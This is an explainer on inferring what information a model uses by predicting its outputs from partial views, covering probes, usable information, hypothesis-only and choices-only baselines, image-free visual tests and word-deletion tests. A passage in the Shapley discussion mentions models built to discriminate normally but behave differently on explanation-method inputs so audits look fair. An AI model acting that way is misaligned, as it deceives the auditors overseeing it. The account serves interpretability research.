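# Predicting a model's outputs from restricted views to reveal what information it uses

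## How a partial view can tell us what a model uses

Predicting a model's outputs from a restricted view is a method for studying which information a machine-learning model relies on. The model being studied is called the target model, and the view is the part of the information available to it that the experimenter does not hold back. A predictor, which may be a small classifier, another language model, a person or the target model itself, receives only the view and guesses what the target model did. If the guesses match much more often than they would without the view, the view is related to the output in some way. It is harder to say how they are related, and most disputes about the method are about this question.

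Most recent work on this topic concerns language models. A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a list of numbers, called activations, for every token. The model uses the last layer's activations to compute a probability for each possible next token. Many current models also write out their reasoning, called the chain of thought, before they answer. A partial view can therefore be part of the input text, the activations at one layer and one token, or the chain of thought, either whole or cut short.

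People cannot read activations directly, so experimenters train a probe, a small classifier that predicts a chosen property from the activations, such as whether a word is a noun. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, stresses that this involves two models and two rounds of training. The original model is trained on its own task and then kept fixed while the probe is trained on its activations. Training the probe does not require the original model to use the property.

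### Outputs, right answers and baselines

The experimenter first runs the target model with everything available and records its outputs as labels. The predictor then guesses each output from the restricted view of that case, and recovery is the share of guesses that match the labels. If the predictor needs training, the experimenter trains it on some of the cases and scores it on the others.

The labels are the target model's own outputs, including its mistakes. Suppose a target model answers two-choice questions and is right 95% of the time. An unrelated model with the same accuracy would match it on about 90.5% of questions if the two made their errors independently (0.95 × 0.95 where both are right, plus 0.05 × 0.05 where both are wrong). This recovery is high only because both models are usually right. The questions the target model gets wrong are the informative ones, because a predictor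 can't match its output there by giving the correct answer.

*How many views does your deep neural network use for prediction?* (Kawano, Kutsuna and Sano, 2024) tests which parts of a photograph suffice for an image classifier. It compares the classifier's prediction on each masked photograph with its prediction on the whole one, without using the true label. Much related work uses labels other than the model's own output. Probes usually learn to predict properties that human annotators marked, and *RORA* (Jiang, Lu and colleagues, 2024) trains new models with and without a written explanation to measure how much the explanation helps them reach a dataset's answer. These scores describe the input or the support for an answer, which may not reflect what the target model did.

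We can't tell whether a recovery of 87.8% is high or low without a baseline, and Belinkov raises the same problem about a probe's accuracy. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) trained probes on BERT, a language model that fills in hidden words. Their probe for the names of people, places and the like reached 93.5% accuracy, while their probe for grammatical relations reached only 76.0%. But most words are not names, so always guessing the most common label scores 86.1% on the names task. The same strategy scores only 11.4% on grammatical relations, so the probe for grammatical relations gained far more from the activations despite its lower accuracy.

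The least demanding baseline is to always guess the most common output. When the view comes with a question, a fairer baseline is a predictor that sees only the question. For activations, some researchers train the same probe on a randomized copy of the network, and Belinkov reports that a probe can decode a good deal even from random features. Rerunning the target model on the full view gives an upper comparison. A model that chooses its words partly at random will not always repeat its output on an identical input, so the rerun shows how much of the output a predictor could recover.

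### Three kinds of predictor

A new predictor trained on the view picks up any regularity that links the view to the output, including regularities in which the target model has no part. Its recovery measures what an outsider could extract given enough examples, and can also include what the predictor has memorized. Belinkov describes a check for memorization. The experimenter gives words random labels, so that a predictor can succeed only by memorizing them, and subtracts the score on this task from the score on the real one. Linear probes tend to show a large difference, while more complex probes often do well on both tasks.

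A ready-made language model that receives the view in a prompt has learned nothing from the target model's past outputs, so its recovery measures what a competent reader would infer. It also draws on its own knowledge of the subject, which is the problem of the two good models again, so the experimenter has to run it both with and without the view. Its failures are weak evidence, because the target model may have an odd habit that no reader would suspect from a single text but that a few thousand labeled examples would reveal.

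Running the target model itself on a cut-down input instead tests whether what remains is enough for that model to give the same output. Kawano and colleagues did this with a photograph that ResNet-101, a standard image network, classified as an Egyptian cat. They found six separate parts of the picture, including an ear and the stripes on the body, that were each enough to keep the classification when they covered everything else with an average color. Forced answering works on the same principle: the experimenter cuts a chain of thought short and makes the target model answer immediately.

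This last approach has to put something in place of the parts of the input it removes. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) points out that this can produce combinations that never occur, so the model has to extrapolate and may behave differently than it normally does. The same paper cites work by Slack and colleagues, who built models that discriminate on ordinary inputs but behave differently on the unrealistic inputs that an explanation method feeds them, so that the explanations look fair.

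### Usable information

Recovery counts correct predictions, so a predictor that was 51% sure of the right output scores the same as one that was 99% sure. Log loss distinguishes them because it depends on the probability *p* that the predictor gave to the output that occurred. The loss is −log₂ *p*, measured in bits. It is 1 bit when *p* is 0.5, about 0.15 bits when *p* is 0.9, and about 3.3 bits when *p* is 0.1.

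Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, built a measure on this. Fix a class of predictors, for instance all linear ones. Let L(nothing) be the lowest average log loss that any member of the class can reach without the view, and L(view) the lowest that any member can reach with it. Then

usable information = L(nothing) − L(view).

The definition requires that members of the class be free to ignore the view, so the average result can never be negative. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) notes that the result for a single case can be negative, because a view that helps on average may still mislead sometimes. With a ready-made reader, even the average can be negative, because nobody has searched the class for the member that predicts best.

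The class of predictors matters because information can be fully present but unusable. Xu and colleagues give the example of an intercepted message in code. Classical information theory places no limit on computation, so it treats the encrypted message and its plain text as equally informative about the enemy's plans, since one determines the other. But any realistic reader can learn almost nothing from the encrypted version. Decrypting it creates usable information, whereas in the classical theory processing a signal can never add information. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021) give an example from language in *Conditional probing*. If every sentence had its own serial number, the numbers would carry exactly as much classical information about grammar as BERT's activations do, though nobody would want to probe them.

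A predictor can fail even when its input fully determines the output. *Null importance* (Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye, 2026) gives an example in which *x* is spread evenly between −1 and 1 and the output is *x*². A linear predictor given *x* can do no better than always predicting the average, because the output rises on both sides of zero and any slope that reduces the error on one side increases it on the other. If the predictor also receives *x*², its error drops to zero, although *x*² adds no information beyond *x*. So when a linear probe fails on a layer's activations, we can safely conclude only that linear probes can't recover the information from them. A richer class of predictors can help, but *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) warns that a sufficiently expressive probe can reach high accuracy by exploiting noise even when the information is absent.

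Hewitt and colleagues extended the measure to capture what a view adds beyond a baseline. Subtracting the baseline's score from the view's score can mislead. Suppose a model's activations encode a word's part of speech only when the word itself is ambiguous, as "run" is. Alone, they would predict parts of speech worse than a list of the words does, so the subtraction would give a negative number, even though the activations hold exactly the information the list lacks. Hewitt and colleagues instead train one predictor on the baseline and the view together, train another on the baseline with a blank in place of the view, and compare the two. In ELMo, an older language model, subtraction put the information about parts of speech at 0.20 bits in the first layer above the word level and 0.16 in the next. The joint comparison gave 0.22 and 0.20, so half of the apparent decline came from the later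 layer losing information that the words already supplied.

### Two toy models

Two very small target models show how far recovery and use can drift apart. Each receives two bits, *a* and *b*.

An input can help predict a model's output even if the model never reads it. Suppose a copying model outputs bit *a*, a fair coin flip, and ignores bit *b*, which equals *a* 90% of the time. A predictor that receives only *b* can guess *b* and get 90% of the outputs right, against a baseline of 50%. Its loss falls from 1 bit to 0.47 bits, so *b* provides 0.53 bits of usable information about the output.

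The exclusive-or model outputs 1 when exactly one of its bits is 1, and 0 otherwise. Here the two bits are independent fair coin flips. Knowing *a* leaves the output as uncertain as before, since *b* is equally likely to make it 0 or 1. A predictor that sees only one bit, whatever its class, is therefore right 50% of the time and gets zero usable information. Both bits together determine the output, but a logistic regression (the usual linear classifier) trained to minimize log loss still gets no usable information from them, because its best fit assigns a probability of one half in all four cases.

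| | Copying model | Exclusive-or model |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline: guess the commonest output | 50% | 50% |
| Recovery by a trained predictor from *a* alone | 100% | 50% |
| Recovery by a trained predictor from *b* alone | 90% | 50% |
| Recovery from both bits, flexible predictor | 100% | 100% |
| Recovery by the target model from *b*, with a coin flip in place of *a* | 50% | 50% |
| Outputs that change when someone flips *a* and holds *b* | 100% | 100% |
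| Outputs that change when someone flips *b* and holds *a* | 0% | 100% |

The result in the fifth row depends on how the experimenter fills in the missing *a*. If a coin flip replaces *a*, the copying model run on *b* does no better than the baseline, which is correct because the model ignores *b*. If the experimenter instead tries to keep the input realistic by sampling *a* according to how often each value accompanies the observed *b*, recovery rises to 82% (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1), and the unused bit appears to matter. In *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) analyze the limiting case where the two bits always agree. They show that realistic filling makes the ignored input appear influential, and they argue for drawing missing inputs independently of the ones kept. That removes the false influence but produces the unnatural combinations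 described earlier, and it is hard to see how to avoid both problems when inputs are strongly correlated.

### Four claims and how to test them

A successful recovery can prompt any of four claims:

- The information is present in the view.
- A given predictor can use it.
- The target model uses it.
- The output depends on it, in the sense that changing it would change the output.

Bit *b* in the copying model satisfies the first two and fails the others. Either bit in the exclusive-or model, taken alone, carries no information about the output, yet the model uses it and the output depends on it. When a logistic regression is given both bits, the information is present but the regression cannot use it. Philosophers and neuroscientists draw similar distinctions. In *Use and usability*, Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026) distinguish information that an internal state carries in a format other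 parts could read from information that has a causal role in the system. They say explicitly that decoding cannot establish the causal role.

The information a model uses is usually the information its output depends on, but the two can differ when information is redundant. Kawano and colleagues' procedure deleted the six parts of the cat photograph one by one, and the network kept predicting "Egyptian cat" until the last part was gone, when it predicted a family of butterflies instead. The ear alone was enough to produce the "Egyptian cat" output, but the output did not depend on the ear when the other parts were present. Conversely, an output may depend on a fact in the input even though the model does not use a particular copy of that fact inside the network, such as one in the activations at a token that later layers never read.

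Recovery cannot test use or dependence because it measures only which values occurred together. Suppose *b* always equals *a*. A model that outputs *a* and a model that outputs *b* then produce identical records, and no predictor can tell them apart, however much data it has. Telling them apart requires an intervention, in which the experimenter sets *b* to a value different from *a* and observes the output.

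Passive records are sometimes enough to show which inputs a model uses, but the conditions are hard to meet in practice. Raskutti and colleagues prove that if the inputs fully determine the output, if they vary continuously and no input is fixed by the others, and if the function is reasonably smooth, then an input adds information beyond all the rest exactly when the function depends on it. The copying model illustrates the idea with bits, since its output always matches *a* in the 10% of cases where *b* differs from *a*. But the experimenter needs every input the model has, and a restricted view leaves out inputs by design. The inputs must also differ from one another often enough, and text is full of near-duplicates.

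An intervention also has to hold the rest of the input fixed. If *b* is 0 or 1 with equal probability, half of the exclusive-or model's outputs are 1 whether *a* is set to 0 or 1. Averages over many runs would therefore suggest that the model doesn't use *a*. We have to compare pairs of runs with the same *b* and different values of *a* to see that flipping *a* always changes the output.

Elazar and colleagues removed information from BERT's activations and measured how well it could still predict words. They trained a linear probe for a grammatical property, removed the directions it relied on, and repeated this with new probes until no linear probe did appreciably better than guessing the most common label. Before the removal, a probe could tell whether a word began a phrase 85% of the time, against a baseline of 59%. Removing that information did not reduce BERT's accuracy, which went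 from 94.00% to 94.21%. Removing information about detailed parts of speech, which a probe had predicted with 90% accuracy, reduced BERT's accuracy from 94.12% to 12.31%. Some of that drop came from the number of directions removed, since removing as many random directions reduced accuracy to 56.47%.

The result for phrase beginnings leaves open whether BERT uses them. Elazar and colleagues removed this information just before the final prediction, and they suggest that BERT may have used it in earlier layers. When they hid the word that BERT had to predict, the same removal lowered accuracy slightly, from 57.71% to 56.89%.

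Work on newer models finds similar gaps between what a probe can read and what the model uses. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, studied a probe for truthfulness in Gemma-2-9B, a Google model that they had instructed to answer true-or-false questions wrongly. They split the activations into thousands of features and deleted a few at a time. Deleting sixteen features that ranked high for both the probe and the model's answer flipped 13% of the answers, and deleting a larger set of this kind flipped 27%. Deleting features that ranked high only for the probe flipped 6%, and deleting random ones flipped 1%. On statements not used to choose the features, the difference was smaller. Deleting the shared features flipped 12.2% of answers and deleting the probe-only features flipped 8.5%, so the probe-only features did have some effect. A probe can also mislead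 about where a model uses information. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) reports that in Chameleon-7B, a model for text and images, a probe distinguished spatial problems from logical ones perfectly at all 32 layers, but an intervention along one direction in the activations had its largest effect at layer 5.

Changing the input and watching the output is also an intervention, and it requires no access to activations. Baker and colleagues give the example of frogs, which reportedly hunt cardboard cutouts that have the general shape and movement of a worm as readily as they hunt real worms. This suggests that the frog detects prey using only the features the cutouts share with worms. They add that the inference fails if the frog uses a different mechanism for such unnatural objects than for worms. The same doubt applies to a language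 model that receives a text with half its sentences missing.

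## Language inference with the premise removed

Natural language inference is the task of classifying whether one sentence, the premise, makes another, the hypothesis, definitely true (entailment), definitely false (contradiction) or neither (neutral). One premise in the Stanford Natural Language Inference (SNLI) dataset is "A woman selling bamboo sticks talking to two men on a loading dock." It entails "There are at least three people on a loading dock" and contradicts "A woman is not taking money for any of her sticks." The hypothesis "A woman is selling bamboo sticks to help provide for her family" is neutral, because the premise doesn't give her reasons.

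For each photo caption in SNLI, which serves as the premise, crowd workers wrote one hypothesis for each of the three labels (entailment, neutral and contradiction), so the labels are almost equally common. The right label should depend on how the two sentences relate. A caption about an empty dock would contradict a hypothesis that three people are standing on it. A classifier that receives only the hypothesis should therefore do no better than one that always guesses the most common label, which is right 34.3% of the time.

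Two groups found that a classifier given only the hypothesis is about twice as accurate on SNLI as always guessing the most common label. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained a simple classifier on only the words and word pairs in each hypothesis. It labeled 67.0% of SNLI correctly. On MultiNLI, a later dataset with more varied premises, it reached about 53%, against a baseline of 35%. Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, tested a neural classifier on ten datasets. It beat always guessing the most common label on six of them and reached 69.0% on SNLI.

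The cause was mostly the crowd workers' habits. To write an entailed hypothesis, they often replaced a specific word with a general one, such as "dog" with "animal", or an exact number with "some". For a neutral one, they added a purpose, such as the bamboo seller supporting her family. For a contradiction, they negated something or described people as asleep, since a sleeping person contradicts almost any activity. Poliak and colleagues list 52 SNLI hypotheses containing "Nobody", all of them contradictions. The instructions may have encouraged these habits. Gururangan and colleagues point out that in the sample workers received, two dogs running through a field became "animals outdoors".

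*Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) reports that hypothesis-only classifiers also do well on inference data written by language models, so these hypotheses contain cues to the label. Classifiers trained on one model's data did much better on other models' data than on SNLI, so different models may produce some of the same cues.

Some hypothesis-only success comes from knowledge of the world instead. One of Poliak and colleagues' datasets asks whether someone or something in a sentence has a given property. Their classifier scored 86.6% on it without seeing the sentence, while the best published result with the sentence was 80.6%. It correctly accepted "Experts were sentient" and rejected "The campaign was sentient". Using such knowledge isn't a linguistic error, but examples that can be solved this way don't test inference from a premise.

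### Shortcuts that a partial view cannot reveal

Gururangan and colleagues used their classifier to divide the SNLI test set into "easy" examples, which it got right, and "hard" ones, which it got wrong. The best full-input model they tested scored 93.4% on the easy examples and 72.7% on the hard ones. They concluded that such models rely heavily on the annotation habits. Hard examples can contain shortcuts of their own, so the 72.7% is not necessarily a measure of real inference.

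Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019), in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, trained BERT classifiers on three versions of SNLI. Accuracy was 88.28% with the full input, 70.10% with the hypothesis alone, and 74.6% with the hypothesis plus the last noun of the premise. The extra 4.5 points equal 15% of the examples that the hypothesis-only classifier had missed. In one of these, the premise describes a boy smiling at the camera, and the hypothesis is "The young boy is crying." The hypothesis-only classifier predicted entailment. Adding the word "camera" changed the prediction to contradiction, probably because the training data included several children who smile at cameras in the premise and cry in the hypothesis. Feng and colleagues call this an artifact because the noun looks useless to a human reader. That label may be too strong, since people do tend to smile for cameras,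 but SNLI was hardly meant to test that inference.

They also built artificial datasets with a perfect shortcut. In one, they copied each SNLI example three times, gave each copy a different label, and replaced its premise with the name of that label. A hypothesis-only classifier then receives identical inputs with conflicting labels and can't beat chance, while a full-input classifier can read the answer off the premise. A premise-only classifier would expose this trick immediately, so in the other dataset they split the answer between the two sentences. They added one code word to the premise and one to the hypothesis, and only the combination determines the label:

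| | B in hypothesis | D in hypothesis | F in hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A in premise** | entailment | neutral | contradiction |
| **C in premise** | contradiction | entailment | neutral |
| **E in premise** | neutral | contradiction | entailment |

Each code word appears once with every label, so a single code word gives no information about the label, just as a single bit gives none in the exclusive-or model. If the dataset consists only of code words, no classifier that receives one half of the input can exceed one-in-three accuracy. A lookup table with nine entries, one for each pair of code words, classifies every example correctly without any knowledge of English.

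A low partial-input score therefore rules out very little, and a stronger predictor may find a pattern even in the same part of the input. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, give an example from HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test of common sense. Other researchers had selected a cleaner subset, GoldenSwag, on which models did worse when prompted with the answer choices alone. When Chandak and colleagues instead trained a small language model on the choices alone, it scored 93% on GoldenSwag and 87% on the original.

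### Editing the premise

High partial-input scores are just as easy to misread, because a model that could often ignore the premise may still use it. In *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, Srikanth and Rudinger (2022) tested whether RoBERTa, a model similar to BERT, ignores the premise when given both sentences. Trained on SNLI, it scored 70% from the hypothesis alone and 91% from both sentences.

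They picked test examples that either the hypothesis-only model or a simple word-counting model had labeled correctly, since these were likely to contain shortcuts. They then rewrote the premise by hand so that the correct label changed, and left the hypothesis alone. In one example, a girl walks an ox through a green field, which contradicts the hypothesis that she is riding it in a desert. In the edited premise, the ox carries her through the Sahara, which entails the hypothesis. A model that ignores the premise must give the same answer both times, so if it was right before the edit, it will be wrong afterward.

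There were 300 edited SNLI examples, 50 for each way of changing one label into another. One author wrote the edits and the other labeled the results without knowing the intended answer. The full-input model's accuracy on them averages 73%, but it varied with the type of edit:

| Original label | New label | Accuracy after the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Contradiction | Entailment | 90% |
| Contradiction | Neutral | 78% |
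| Neutral | Contradiction | 78% |
| Entailment | Neutral | 76% |
| Entailment | Contradiction | 76% |
| Neutral | Entailment | 42% |

Another 300 edits gave 75% and 76% in the two directions on a related task, where an extra sentence makes a hypothesis more or less likely. Srikanth and Rudinger also checked that their edits hadn't introduced new giveaway words. A word-counting model given the full input scored only 16% on the edited SNLI examples and 24.3% on the others.

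They concluded that a high partial-input score shows that a model could ignore the context, but not that it does. The numbers support this, though the 42% is a real exception, and they attribute some of the failures to strong cues in the unedited sentence. The edits also make the premise and annotators' habits point to different labels. In ordinary examples both usually point to the same label, and the model may be using either or both.

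### Using the model's own answers as labels

Most of these scores measure accuracy on the dataset's labels, not agreement with a target model's outputs. Feng and colleagues' full-input classifier was right 88.3% of the time and their hypothesis-only classifier 70.1%. The two could therefore agree on anywhere from 58.4% to 81.8% of the examples, depending on where their errors fall.

To measure recovery, we would train the hypothesis-only predictor on the full-input model's answers. The annotators' habits would then matter only as far as the model had learned them. If the model wrongly answered "contradiction" whenever a hypothesis contained "nobody", a predictor trained on its answers could learn this, whereas one trained on the correct labels would be penalized for the same mistake. High recovery still wouldn't prove that the model ignored the premise, because the premise often supports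 the same answer.

*Sources of Hallucination by Large Language Models on Inference Tasks* (2023) comes close to this design and adds an intervention. The experimenters asked language models whether a premise entailed a hypothesis and, separately, whether the hypothesis was true, without giving a premise. The models answered "entail" more often for hypotheses they judged true. True hypotheses might also be entailed more often in the dataset, which could explain this result, so the experimenters substituted random premises that did not entail the hypotheses. The models still answered "entail" more often for hypotheses they judged true, so in this case the hypothesis alone did influence the answer.

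### Multiple-choice tests without the question

Researchers now run the same test on multiple-choice exams by removing the question and keeping the answer options. Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025) tested twelve language models this way in *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, and all of them beat random guessing. GPT-5 got 55.7% on ARC, a test of grade-school science where guessing scores about 25%.

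Training a predictor reveals more than prompting it. On MMLU-Pro, a harder exam with ten options per question, Chandak and colleagues' small model scored 23% when they prompted it with the options and 41% after they trained it on the options alone. So the options contain patterns that a model may not exploit without training.

A model that answers correctly without seeing the question may be reasoning about the options rather than relying on a superficial pattern. Balepur and colleagues read 180 chains of thought that three models wrote when given only the answer options from ARC. Some relied on weak cues, such as picking 1.5 because it was the "messiest" number, but others recalled facts, eliminated false statements or tried to reconstruct the missing question. When a model guessed at the question and then chose the right option, its guess matched the original question 83% of the time, compared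 with 9% when it chose wrongly. They treat these texts only as soft evidence, because a chain of thought may not reflect what produced the answer.

An earlier study, *Is Your Large Language Model Knowledgeable or a Choices-Only Cheater?* (Balepur and Rudinger, 2024), uses the multiple-choice counterpart of editing the premise. It pairs questions that have the same two options but different correct answers, so a model that ignores the question can only score 50%. Twelve models ranked in nearly the same order on 820 such questions as on the original tests (a rank correlation of about 0.9, where 1 means identical order), so it is unlikely that some had risen in the ranking by ignoring questions. However, a weakness shared equally by all twelve wouldn't have changed the order.

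### Visual tests without the image

In *Mirage* (2026), Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues gave GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and two Gemini models the questions from six visual tests without the images or videos. On average, the models kept 70–80% of their usual accuracy, but this ratio isn't corrected for guessing. On MicroVQA, a microscopy test with five answer options, GPT-5.1 scored 43.8% without images and 61.5% with them, a ratio of 71%. If we subtract the 20% expected by chance from both scores, the ratio falls to 57%.

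The prompt also matters. GPT-5.1 usually did worse when Asadi and colleagues told it that the image was missing and asked it to guess. They suggest that it uses different strategies depending on the prompt, though they didn't examine its internals. An experimenter who only asked for guesses would underestimate how much can be inferred from the text. Training helped here too. A text-only model with 3 billion parameters, trained on chest X-ray questions with the images removed, beat the leading multimodal models and outscored radiologists by more than 10% on average.

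Asadi and colleagues then removed every question that any of three models had answered correctly without the image. Only 240 of MicroVQA's 1,042 questions remained, and GPT-5.1 scored 15.4% on them with the image, which is below chance. The model may have been repeating the wrong answers it gave without the image, or the remaining questions may have had unusually tempting wrong options. Comparing its answers to each question with and without the image would help distinguish these explanations.

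How much the image matters varies widely between tests. Across the ten subject areas in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026), the image added between 1.2 and 77.3 percentage points of accuracy. In *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026), Google's Gemma4-31B scored 100% without images on a multiple-choice task with a fixed layout, while removing the images from other tasks lowered models' scores by up to 60 points.

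Even a test that models fail without the image may not require them to look at the relevant object. In *Seeing without Looking*, Lan, Walter and colleagues (2026) asked models whether a given object appeared in a photograph. Without the photograph, seven models fell to near chance. But when they blacked out only the object, Qwen3-VL-32B still answered that it was there 90% of the time, down from 96%. The blacked-out shape may have revealed what the object was, so they also replaced objects with unrelated ones. Six models still answered "yes" in 27% to 63% of cases, which suggests that the rest of the scene was often enough. However, these edits shrank the difference between the log probabilities of "yes" and "no" even in cases where the answer stayed the same, so counting only changed answers would understate the object's influence.

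## Deleting parts of the input

Withholding the premise or the image removes one large piece of the input that the experimenter chose in advance. Researchers can also delete single words or sentences and use the target model itself as the predictor, running it on what remains to search for the parts its output depends on.

Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018), in *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, pushed this as far as it would go, with a procedure called input reduction. (Three of them later built the code-word datasets in which neither sentence alone reveals the label.) It works as follows:

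1. Run the target model on the full input and note its output.
2. Score each word by how much the probability of that output falls when the word is missing.
3. Delete the word with the lowest score.
4. Score the remaining words again and repeat, stopping just before the output would change.

Scoring this way takes one run of the model per word, so they used a faster approximation based on gradients, which measure how the probability responds to small changes in the numbers that represent each word. They also tried several deletion orders in parallel to search for the shortest remaining input.

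"Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult" describes experiments that removed words from the questions in SQuAD, a reading test whose answers are phrases from a paragraph, the hypotheses in SNLI, and the questions in VQA, a test about photographs. The paragraph, premise or photograph stayed intact. On average, 2.3 words of a SQuAD question, 1.5 words of an SNLI hypothesis and 2.3 words of a VQA question were enough for the model to give the same output. When "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" was cut to "did", the model still gave the correct answer, and its confidence rose from 0.78 to 0.91. Over whole datasets, confidence fell slightly on SQuAD and SNLI and rose on VQA.

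Recovery is always 100% here because the procedure stops before the output changes. To test whether the reduced inputs made sense, Feng and colleagues took 200 examples per task that the model had answered correctly. They gave the originals to one group of crowd workers and the reduced versions to another.

| Task | Human accuracy, original | Human accuracy, reduced |
|---|---|---|
| SQuAD (overlap with the right phrase) | 80.6% | 31.7% |
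| SNLI, entailment | 76.4% | 27.7% |
| SNLI, neutral | 55.4% | 52.7% |
| SNLI, contradiction | 76.2% | 60.6% |
| VQA | 76.1% | 40.6% |

Accuracy on neutral examples hardly fell, probably because "neutral" is the natural answer when a hypothesis has lost most of its words. The workers also compared each reduced input with one randomly cut to the same length, and preferred the reduced one only about half the time.

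One SQuAD paragraph gives the practice grounds of two football teams, the Panthers and the Broncos. When the model had to answer where the Broncos practiced for the Super Bowl, the procedure deleted "Broncos" first. Without that word, nobody can tell which team the question is about, but the model still answered "Stanford University" with about the same confidence. So its answer did not depend on the presence of the team's name. Replacing "Broncos" with "Panthers" would have been a better test of whether the model ignores the name, because the correct answer would have changed.

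The importance scores are also unstable. In a question about which company won a free advertisement, "advertisement" was the most important word at the second step and the least important at the third, after the procedure deleted only one unimportant word. A ranking of words by importance therefore holds only for the exact text it was computed on.

### Sufficiency and comprehensiveness

Input reduction looks only at whether the output stays the same. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a collection of seven datasets in which people marked the words supporting each answer, defined two scores that use the probability of the output instead. For any selection of words to keep,

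sufficiency = p(output given the full input) − p(output given only the kept words)

comprehensiveness = p(output given the full input) − p(output given everything except the kept words).

Suppose a model gives its output a probability of 0.90 on a full movie review, 0.85 on five selected words, and 0.30 on the review without those five words. Sufficiency is then 0.90 − 0.85 = 0.05, and comprehensiveness is 0.90 − 0.30 = 0.60. Confusingly, a low sufficiency score means the words are sufficient. Some later papers subtract the sufficiency score from 1 so that higher is better.

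Sufficiency is close to recovery by the target model itself, while comprehensiveness tests whether the output depends on the selected words. Part of an input can do well on one measure and badly on the other. The ear in the cat photograph of Kawano and colleagues was enough for the classification but not necessary, so both scores for it could be near zero. This kind of redundancy is common where models do well. ResNet-101 was right about 53.8% of the images in which Kawano and colleagues found a single sufficient part, and about 93.7% of those in which they found ten or more. In the exclusive-or model, each bit is necessary but not enough. Replacing either bit with a coin flip gives an output of 50%, so both scores for a single bit are 0.5.

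Both scores need a baseline. DeYoung and colleagues ranked words by importance, deleted or kept the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50%, and compared the average scores with those of a random ranking. On movie reviews, they tested LIME, which ranks words by running the model on many altered copies of the text. Deleting LIME's top words lowered the probability of the output by 0.187 on average, compared with 0.058 for random words. Keeping only LIME's top words lowered it by 0.093, compared with 0.330 for random words. On a version of SNLI with human-marked words, keeping only LIME's top words lowered the probability by 0.389, compared with 0.487 for random words, so much of the drop came from the model handling fragments badly rather than from a bad selection.

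An empty input is another useful baseline besides a random selection, and Carton, Rathore and Tan (2020) tested it in *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales*. One of their datasets contains Wikipedia comments in which people had highlighted any personal attacks. A harmless comment such as "makes sense . have a good one ." has no highlights, so the kept text is empty. The classifier gave "no attack" almost the same probability on the empty text as it gave the full comment, a difference of 0.029, because "no attack" was its default output. The empty text therefore counts as nearly sufficient under the usual definition.

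Carton and colleagues therefore divide each difference by the drop in probability from the full input to the empty one. In the movie-review example, if the model gives the output a probability of 0.30 on an empty input, that drop is 0.60. Keeping only the five words lowers the probability by 0.05, so they recover 92% of what the full review adds. If the empty input already gives 0.84, the full review adds only 0.06, and the same five words recover 17% of it, even though the raw sufficiency score is still 0.05.

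Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2025), in *Learning from Sufficient Rationales*, reached a related conclusion from experiments with four small language models on six kinds of classification task. They expected that human-marked words with good sufficiency scores would be easy for a model to identify and would improve its accuracy if it was trained to attend to them. They found neither. They argue that sufficiency mostly captures the effect of the words left out, and they propose calling it "contextual impact". This follows almost directly from the formula, which compares the model's confidence before and after the rest of the text disappears. The effect can go either way. In one movie review, the words "the greatest family-oriented" gave a higher probability of "positive" alone than in the full sentence, so the score was negative. On average, the rest of the text raised BERT's confidence in the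 right answer and lowered that of ModernBERT, a newer model of similar size. The same selection of words can therefore look sufficient for one model and insufficient for another. (Kamp and colleagues measured the probability of the correct label, which is not always the model's own output.)

A selection can also score well without making sense to a person. In *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques*, Namazov, Koref and Habernal (2026) trained a classifier to predict whether the European Court of Human Rights had found a violation, and used two techniques to extract the passages behind its predictions. The passages scored well on the normalized measures but differed substantially from what legal experts considered the reasons for a violation. The expert comparison covered only ten cases. If this mismatch holds more widely, the classifier may be predicting violations from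 legally irrelevant details, and the good scores would correctly indicate that those details affect its predictions.

### Inputs unlike anything in training

All these tests give the target model text or images that it would normally never see. *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (2021) explains why this is a problem. A classifier trained on whole sentences hasn't been trained on sentences full of gaps or mask symbols. If its output changes, the cause may be the missing information or the unfamiliar format. An unchanged output is ambiguous too, because the model may have a default answer for any input it can't interpret.

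Feng and colleagues think the models stayed confident when the question was reduced to "did" because nobody had trained them to be uncertain about nonsense. To test a remedy, they trained the models further to give uncertain outputs on reduced inputs. Accuracy on ordinary examples barely changed (77.4% before and 78.0% after on SQuAD), but the average reduced SQuAD question grew from 2.3 words to 5.0. So the number of words left depends partly on how a model treats fragments, which can differ a lot between models that perform equally well on full questions.

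*ICE* (2026) compares deleting words with replacing them with other text, and concludes that the choice affects how faithful an explanation appears. Replacement keeps the input more natural, but the new words may carry some of the same signal as the old ones, which makes the original words look less important than they were. However, Kamp and colleagues got similar sufficiency scores whether they removed words or masked them.

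One response is to accept deletion tests only for models trained on inputs with parts deleted. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) includes this condition in its definition of a faithful explanation, which must predict the effects of interventions of a kind that the model's training covered. For deletions, this means that the training must have included masked contexts. This works for models designed to meet the requirement, but most models that people want to study were not designed that way.

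The results of a deletion test are still true despite this objection. When the question is cut to the word "did", the model does answer "Colorado Springs experiments". But it is uncertain whether the same thing happens inside the model when it is given the whole question.

### Retraining on the cut inputs

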